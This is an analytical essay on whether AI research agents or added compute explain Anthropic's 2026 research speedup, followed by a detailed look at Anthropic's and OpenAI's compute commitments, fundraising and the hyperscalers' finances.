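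For extra compute to account for 36 per cent of a doubling, Anthropic would need about 1.74 times as much research compute as on its earlier trend, which means roughly sevenfold growth in a year instead of fourfold. Its total compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was only about five times as high as a year earlier. Research compute could still have grown sevenfold if its share of the bill had risen from about 60 per cent, the 2025 average, to about 84 per cent. Serving customers took up less than a third of the bill in the first half of 2026, which doesn't rule out such a rise, but it would be a large change.

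If research compute grew fivefold, in line with total compute, it would explain about 14 per cent of the doubling. AI labour would then explain about 66 per cent, if METR is right about the other 20.

The calculation could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's supply of chips probably grew more slowly than its spending because short-term capacity was expensive, which would favour AI labour as the explanation. But spending might have grown less than fourfold if AI had not made research compute so useful, in which case AI caused a larger increase in compute than a comparison with the old trend suggests.

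### Two causes that depend on each other

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an effect of AI. Better AI researchers gave Anthropic more reason to buy research compute, and the added compute let them test more of their ideas. METR may have credited AI with the whole effect, including the effect of the chips that AI gave Anthropic a reason to buy. Tadepalli considers this a charitable reading of the 80 per cent. The same advances in AI also brought in the revenue that paid for many of those chips.

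Suppose a rival gets AI researchers as good as Anthropic's but can't afford more research compute. Its gain depends on how much of the doubling came from AI labour. If AI labour accounted for 80 per cent, the rival's research would speed up by about 1.74 times, and in a year it would make about 21 months of progress at the old pace. Under Tadepalli's split, it would speed up by only 1.36 times and make about 16 months of progress, while Anthropic would still make 21 from AI and compute together. The rough check against spending puts the rival's progress at about 19 months.

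So a rival with equally good models could probably get most of the benefit without matching Anthropic's purchases, at least at first. But AI researchers need chips of their own, so a lab without enough chips to run them would get less than these figures suggest, even with the same model.

The dispute also affects what we can infer from the speedup about future bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that more labour has already sped up Anthropic's research about twofold, which rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute will hold back automated research. A twofold speedup from labour would be hard to reconcile with a ceiling of two, the lowest in the range he took from economic studies. But if labour sped up research only 1.36 times, and Anthropic bought more compute at the same time, the evidence against a low ceiling is much weaker. Davidson still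 thinks that a shortage of compute could slow progress later.

Tadepalli's account is hard to reconcile with the employees' estimates. If AI had made them twelve times as productive and Anthropic had increased research compute to match, algorithms would have improved about twelve times as fast, far more than METR found. Either the employees greatly overestimated their gains or compute grew by much less than Tadepalli's argument implies. Because the polls were so informal, overestimation explains at least part of the discrepancy.

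### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic has proposed figures that labs could publish on how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents that perform it, and how the labs divide their compute. On the first measure, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led had reached 26 per cent by August. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from the rise since February that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months is a short record for such a forecast, and the tasks that AI takes over last may be the hardest.

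In Anthropic's data on coding sessions, Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. A session counted as a success if another copy of Claude judged that the first had finished the task without needing correction. Research staff also reported a roughly fourfold gain in output in March, though Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

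These figures are strong evidence that AI was doing much more of the research by the summer, but they don't measure how much faster the research went as a result. An AI that takes over a quarter of the work could save researchers a great deal of time or almost none, depending on whether other work was waiting on it. Some of the additional output was also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a class of software errors, a job that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

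The third measure, how a lab divides its compute, could help settle the argument between METR and Tadepalli, but Anthropic has published a breakdown for only one week in July. A series of breakdowns going back to 2024 would show whether research compute grew faster once AI researchers improved. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment. Anthropic now plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these measures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

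### What data from other labs would show

If a lab's AI and compute grew together, it is hard to tell from that lab alone which of them sped up its research. Labs where only one of the two grew quickly would be more informative.

OpenAI is the closest comparison because it also has strong coding agents but its compute spending has grown somewhat more slowly. If AI labour was the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up, OpenAI's research should have sped up by a similar amount once its agents became good enough. nostalgebraist sees no sign of this in public benchmark scores, where OpenAI's rate of improvement has stayed roughly constant since the jump in 2024. The frontier is not moving four times as fast as it did before 2024, as it would be if reasoning models and then useful research agents had each doubled the pace.

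That is a serious objection to METR's view, although public scores may miss recent changes. Some of Anthropic's acceleration became visible only with the unreleased models, and outsiders have no equivalent list for OpenAI. OpenAI's text-prediction error has also fallen much faster since February 2026, which may be an early sign of a second acceleration.

OpenAI's own figures on how its researchers use AI don't answer the same question either, because its supply of chips grew at the same time. No outside group appears to have assessed the pace of OpenAI's research as METR assessed Anthropic's. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI, but Bot Mutiny reports that they were testing how the company monitors its AI agents.

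Google would be the most useful comparison, because its DeepMind division probably had more compute than Anthropic but was behind at agentic coding. If DeepMind's research sped up as much as Anthropic's despite weaker agents, the likelier cause would be compute or some advance common to the whole field. If it sped up less, the case that AI labour accelerated Anthropic's research would be stronger. Google does not appear to have published how DeepMind's research compute has changed over time or how much of its research AI performs.

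## Who can keep paying for more compute

If extra compute helped speed up Anthropic's research in 2026, the future pace of that research depends partly on whether the company can keep buying more. Any buyer, whether a lab or a hyperscaler, has to commit the money long before it knows how much revenue the chips will bring in.

### How much Anthropic has promised

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments rose from $517 billion to $901 billion between early September and mid-November 2026. Anthropic signed new contracts during those weeks, but the totals also count different things:

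| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | 6 September | Deals announced over eleven months, added up by journalists |
| $518 billion | 28 September | Contracts with six suppliers in Anthropic's confidential draft filing |
| $630 billion | 27 October | Seven infrastructure contracts in the public filing |
| About $800 billion | 28 October | All compute commitments in the public filing, by an outside reader's estimate |
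| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same total, updated |

The lowest figure comes from The Information, a news site. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic never published it. The $518 billion total comes from the contracts themselves. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, breaks it down by supplier: $161.2 billion for equipment leases involving Broadcom, at least $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI business, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and more than $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD.

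When Anthropic's filing became public in October, Tully counted $630 billion in the company's main infrastructure contracts, while Mowshowitz put all its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Rijo notes that the October version left the total blank, so readers had to add up the commitments themselves. Anthropic added the total a week later, including leases that have not started and deals it signed after 30 September.

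The $900.9 billion total could rise to more than $1 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), Anthropic expects that contracts without a fixed price could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion as suppliers deliver the capacity.

Anthropic may never pay some of its compute commitments. About $213.8 billion of them carry a right to cancel or depend on unmet conditions, such as suppliers securing finance or facilities, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). Part of Anthropic's future compute therefore depends on whether its suppliers can get financing.

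### When the payments fall due

At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year, so $900.9 billion is more than 13 years of sales. If revenue tripled every year, to $203 billion and then $610 billion, three years of sales would almost cover it. Neither comparison shows whether Anthropic can pay, because the payments run until 2045 and revenue has to cover other costs too. The schedule in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) is more useful:

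| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The hardest years are 2028 to 2030, when Anthropic's payments average about three times its annualised third-quarter compute bill. It spent 58 per cent of that quarter's revenue on compute. If it keeps spending that share, revenue growth of about 41 per cent a year from October's run rate of $81 billion would be enough to cover everything due by the end of 2030 from sales alone. Revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter alone, a quarter that disappointed investors.

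The contracts are therefore less alarming than the headline total makes them look, but they cover only capacity that Anthropic has already ordered. The $70.7 billion due in the coming year is about 1.8 times the third-quarter rate of compute spending, well short of the fourfold yearly growth of recent years. To keep up that growth, Anthropic would have to sign contracts for much more capacity.

Growth of 41 per cent a year for four years is also far from guaranteed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic has fixed bills but customers who can leave at any time. In the first nine months of 2026, 79 per cent of its revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, and the rest from subscriptions. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract. In 2025, two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue.

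Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company loses customers to competitors if it orders too little compute, and may not earn enough to pay for it if it orders too much. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth case, near the tenth percentile of the outcomes it considers possible.

That may be less cautious than it sounds, because the low-growth case must have risen a great deal since then. At about the same time, Anthropic told investors that it would spend $180 billion renting servers through 2029. Its signed commitments through 2030 are now two and a half times as large. Revenue grew much faster in 2026 than the company expected, which justifies some of the increase but also means that Anthropic based its largest commitments on its best year.

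### The money Anthropic has raised

Anthropic has used up surprisingly little of its investors' money. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion. Most of that money was new, as Anthropic ended 2025 with $20.3 billion, then raised $30 billion in February in a round led by GIC (2026) and the investment firm Coatue, and another $65 billion in May.

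Anthropic's public offering in November brought in far more. Anthropic (2026) reports receiving $91.6 billion from it and about $26 billion from a private sale to seven companies at the same price, before fees. Together with the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September, this comes to about $250 billion, minus what it has spent since. That is three and a half times what its contracts require it to pay over the coming year. Sean also counts $14.8 billion of credit that Anthropic had arranged but not used.

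The seven companies in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All of them make chips or rent out computing capacity, so they were partly financing demand for their own products. Their $26 billion would cover a little over four months of Anthropic's payments for the coming year. Their investment is weak evidence of what the company is worth, since a supplier can gain from investing even if the shares do badly. The $91.6 billion from the public offering is better evidence.

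Selling new shares is a convenient way to pay for chips while the share price is high. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). At that price, selling new shares worth 5 per cent of the company would raise about $100 billion. If revenue growth stalled, however, the share price would probably fall just when Anthropic most needed outside money.

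Lenders also fund compute through debt that doesn't appear on the AI company's balance sheet. Forkast describes $71 billion of debt owed by special-purpose companies set up only to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic, which has to make the lease payments. Broadcom has promised to make up some of the difference if the chips are worth less than expected. That promise covers about $30 billion of the safest part of the debt, so investors treat this part almost like a loan to Broadcom.

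### OpenAI's larger plan

According to Parekh, OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030, up from a forecast of $665 billion earlier in 2026. The nearest equivalent for Anthropic is the $452 billion of commitments that fall before the end of 2030. The figures aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI's is a forecast and Anthropic's covers only signed contracts.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
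|---|---|---|
| Compute spending through 2030 | $452 billion, signed | About $750 billion, forecast |
| Revenue run rate, autumn 2026 | $81 billion | About $50 billion |
| Compute spending ÷ run rate | 5.6 | 15 |
| Yearly revenue growth needed to pay from sales | About 41% | Slightly over 100% |
| Largest sum raised at one time in 2026 | $118 billion | $122 billion |

The growth rates are based on the assumptions that both companies spend 58 per cent of revenue on compute and that OpenAI's forecast includes the $50 billion it planned to spend in 2026. That leaves an average of $175 billion a year from 2027 to 2030. OpenAI would then have to more than double its revenue every year for four years. It has grown faster than that in the past, but its run rate did not rise in October or November.

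OpenAI can fill the gap with investors' money for a while. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to AnIntent, which cites TechCrunch. If every quarter's operating loss matched the third quarter's $10.9 billion, that sum would last less than three years. The money would run out sooner if compute spending rose as planned and revenue did not keep up.

OpenAI has one advantage in a downturn, because part of its spending plan is only a forecast, which is easier to cut than a contract. But some of the plan is already under contract, including the $300 billion deal with Oracle.

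The comparison supports the view that the lab with the highest revenue can keep buying compute. Anthropic can pay for its existing commitments from sales if they grow modestly, while OpenAI needs either exceptional growth or repeated help from investors. OpenAI still plans to have more compute. It told investors in April that it would have 30 gigawatts by 2030. By September, Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts, on top of the one or two it already had.

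### The hyperscalers' own finances

Arete, a research firm, found that hyperscalers' capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) takes nearly all the cash their operations bring in. Hyperscalers look like the safest buyers because they have profits from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping, but that cash already includes those profits.

A company that already invests all of its cash flow can keep investing at the same rate, but it needs outside money to increase its investment faster than its cash flow grows. Suppose a hyperscaler has a cash flow of $100 billion a year and invests all of it. If its cash flow grows by 20 per cent a year and its investment by 50 per cent, then two years later it has a cash flow of $144 billion and invests $225 billion. It has to borrow the other $81 billion or sell shares.

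Even Google, which owns more AI compute than any other company, is looking for outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out.

Hyperscalers also owe a great deal that doesn't appear as debt. The European Central Bank estimates that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of commitments outside their balance sheets in the second quarter of 2026, and warns that these can have the same economic effects as debt. Many are probably leases or equipment orders. Amazon alone has signed $165 billion of leases that have not started.

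Some of these commitments form chains. Microsoft, for example, rents some of its AI chips from other companies and rents out capacity to labs. If a lab stopped paying, Microsoft would still owe rent to its suppliers. Because of these chains, adding up every company's commitments counts some chips twice.

Labs' contracts help hyperscalers borrow, because lenders can see future income. Amazon's cloud business had about $578 billion of future sales under contract at the end of September, and Anthropic's minimum payments made up about 19 per cent of that. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft would total about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over the contracts.

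But the owners have to spend most of the money first. Parekh puts the cost of an AI data centre at more than $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 11 gigawatts that Amazon and Google are to supply to Anthropic would cost about $550 billion, and Anthropic has agreed to pay a little over $300 billion for them over roughly ten years. Amazon and Google design their own chips, which should make their data centres considerably cheaper, and they can use the buildings for longer than ten years. They still have to pay for the chips years before Anthropic's rent covers the cost.

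The case that compute owners gain most therefore depends partly on the labs' revenue. Hyperscalers could carry on without the labs but couldn't easily justify building at the present pace.

### Money now, chips later

New revenue does little to help a lab in the first year, because the compute it pays for often takes a year or more to arrive. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to take about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from Google and Broadcom. According to InterCapital, the capacity will arrive from 2027 through 2031. Anthropic's contract with Microsoft, signed in November 2025, started a year later. A data centre typically takes a couple of years to build, often more.

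Suppliers can also deliver late. In October 2026, Microsoft told investors that some of the chips it rents from others were arriving later than planned. Anthropic can protect its cash by canceling any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, but it would still lack the chips.

These delays weaken the revenue-compute loop in a race with the software feedback loop. Suppose a rival discovers a method that doubles its algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic could match it by doubling its compute, but even if it ordered the chips that day, most would take at least a year to arrive. By the usual estimates, algorithmic efficiency across the industry would rise another three- to tenfold in that year. Moving chips from customers to research would be quicker, but it would increase Anthropic's research compute by at most 50% and cut the revenue that pays for new chips.

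A rich lab can avoid the wait by paying to use chips that another company already has running. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX provided extra capacity in May and June 2026. But few companies have a spare data centre of that size, and compute at short notice is expensive.

A lab can respond best to a rival's breakthrough if it ordered compute a year or two earlier, or if it belongs to a company that uses chips for other purposes. Google, for example, could move chips from its cloud business or its own products to DeepMind within weeks, except those it has promised to customers. High revenue helps a lab most in a long contest in which no rival suddenly pulls ahead.

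### What money can't buy

Above a certain rate of spending, extra money raises chip prices instead of producing more chips, because once factories are making all the chips they can, a lab that wants more has to outbid other buyers. Anthropic predicts in its draft filing that demand for advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute".

Electricity is another limit. OpenAI's plan for 2030 needs 30 gigawatts, enough to power 30 cities the size of San Francisco. Grid connections and power stations take years to build. Data centres also need land, water and planning permission, and local opposition can delay a site even if the chips are ready.

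OpenAI's plan to reach 30 gigawatts by the end of 2030 already implies slower growth. It had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so its power supply would have to grow by about 74 per cent a year, whereas its compute spending recently tripled each year. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, so its compute would grow faster than its power supply, but probably more slowly than before.

The economy sets a limit too. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent on compute at a rate of about $39 billion a year. The time that spending would take to reach a given size is

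years = log(target ÷ present spending) ÷ log(yearly growth)

If a company's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach $3 trillion, about a tenth of annual US GDP, in a little over three years and exceed all of US GDP in less than five. At threefold growth, it would exceed GDP in six years. One company can't spend more than a country produces, so growth has to slow sharply by around the end of the decade, unless AI makes the economy grow far faster than it ever has.

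Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the software feedback loop can't yet sustain itself without more chips, so slower growth in compute would probably slow research too. If the loop becomes self-sustaining before spending levels off, the lab with the best algorithms could keep accelerating afterward. If not, the labs' relative positions may depend on how much compute each had secured by then.

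### If revenue keeps tripling

If both labs tripled their revenue every year, Anthropic's run rate would rise from $81 billion in October 2026 to $243 billion a year later and $729 billion in October 2028. If it still spent 58 per cent of its revenue on compute, it could by then spend about $420 billion a year, over three times the average it has committed to for that period. OpenAI's revenue would reach about $450 billion, and it could spend $260 billion a year on compute, more than it has forecast it will need.

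In this future, both labs could pay their bills and would want much more compute than they had ordered. They would bid against each other, and against Google and Meta, for a limited supply of chips and power. Chipmakers and every owner of unreserved capacity would benefit. Anthropic's early contracts would look cheap. Hyperscalers could borrow easily because their tenants' revenue would be growing.

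Companies that had ordered too little compute would lose out. A small lab without a wealthy parent company could have excellent researchers and still be unable to afford enough chips to test their ideas. Google would also face a harder choice between giving its chips to DeepMind and renting them out at very high prices.

The boom would have to end within a few years. Two more years of tripling would take Anthropic's revenue to about $6.6 trillion, more than a fifth of the current US economy. AI companies could earn that much only if they took over a very large share of the world's paid work. If revenue grows faster before it slows, data centre owners will have started building more capacity for customers who may no longer need it.

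### If growth stops

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $81 billion a year and 58 per cent of it still went on compute, sales would cover about $200 billion of the $452 billion due by the end of 2030. Anthropic had almost exactly the remaining $252 billion after its share sale, so it could honour its contracts without raising more money. But it would have almost nothing left at the end of the decade and could not order more compute.

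It would almost certainly cancel some contracts before then. The SpaceX agreement is the obvious candidate because it has a short notice period, and ending it could save up to $37 billion a year.

A fall in revenue would be much more dangerous. If sales dropped to half of October's rate, Anthropic would be about $100 billion short by the end of 2030, even after spending all its cash. Sales could fall that far if rivals offered equally good models and prices kept falling. Cancelling contracts might still save the company, but would leave it with less compute to catch up with.

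OpenAI would have to change its plans sooner. If its revenue stayed at $50 billion a year and 58 per cent of that went to compute, it would have $29 billion a year to spend, while it forecasts spending an average of $175 billion. Investors would have to supply nearly $150 billion a year, more than OpenAI raised in March. They might do so if they expected it to reach far more capable AI first. Otherwise OpenAI would have to give up most of the planned expansion.

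Shareholders would lose first, including Amazon and Google, whose stakes in Anthropic were worth about $308 billion at the sale price. If the shares lost half that value, the two companies would lose $154 billion, more than four years of the minimum payments Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. Their shares don't protect them against losing Anthropic as a customer, because the shares and Anthropic's business would lose value at the same time.

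Lenders and suppliers would be the next to lose money if Anthropic could not make its lease payments. The special-purpose companies would take back the TPUs and try to rent or sell them in a market full of unwanted chips. Broadcom would have to cover part of the loss on the safest debt, and the other lenders would bear the rest. Broadcom would also suffer as a supplier, since the equipment leases involving it were the largest single item in Anthropic's draft filing.

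SpaceX would probably lose its tenant first and have to find another or use the chips for Grok. Oracle would be in a worse position because it has a $300 billion contract with a single customer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could absorb larger losses. They could stop ordering chips, delay sites they had not started and move some capacity to other customers, but they would still owe rent on leased buildings.

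If the market for AI disappoints investors, Google is probably the company most able to keep buying compute. It has advertising income, pays less for its own chips, and could give DeepMind any capacity that Anthropic no longer wanted. Meta could do something similar on a smaller scale. Both would have to persuade their shareholders to keep paying for AI research.
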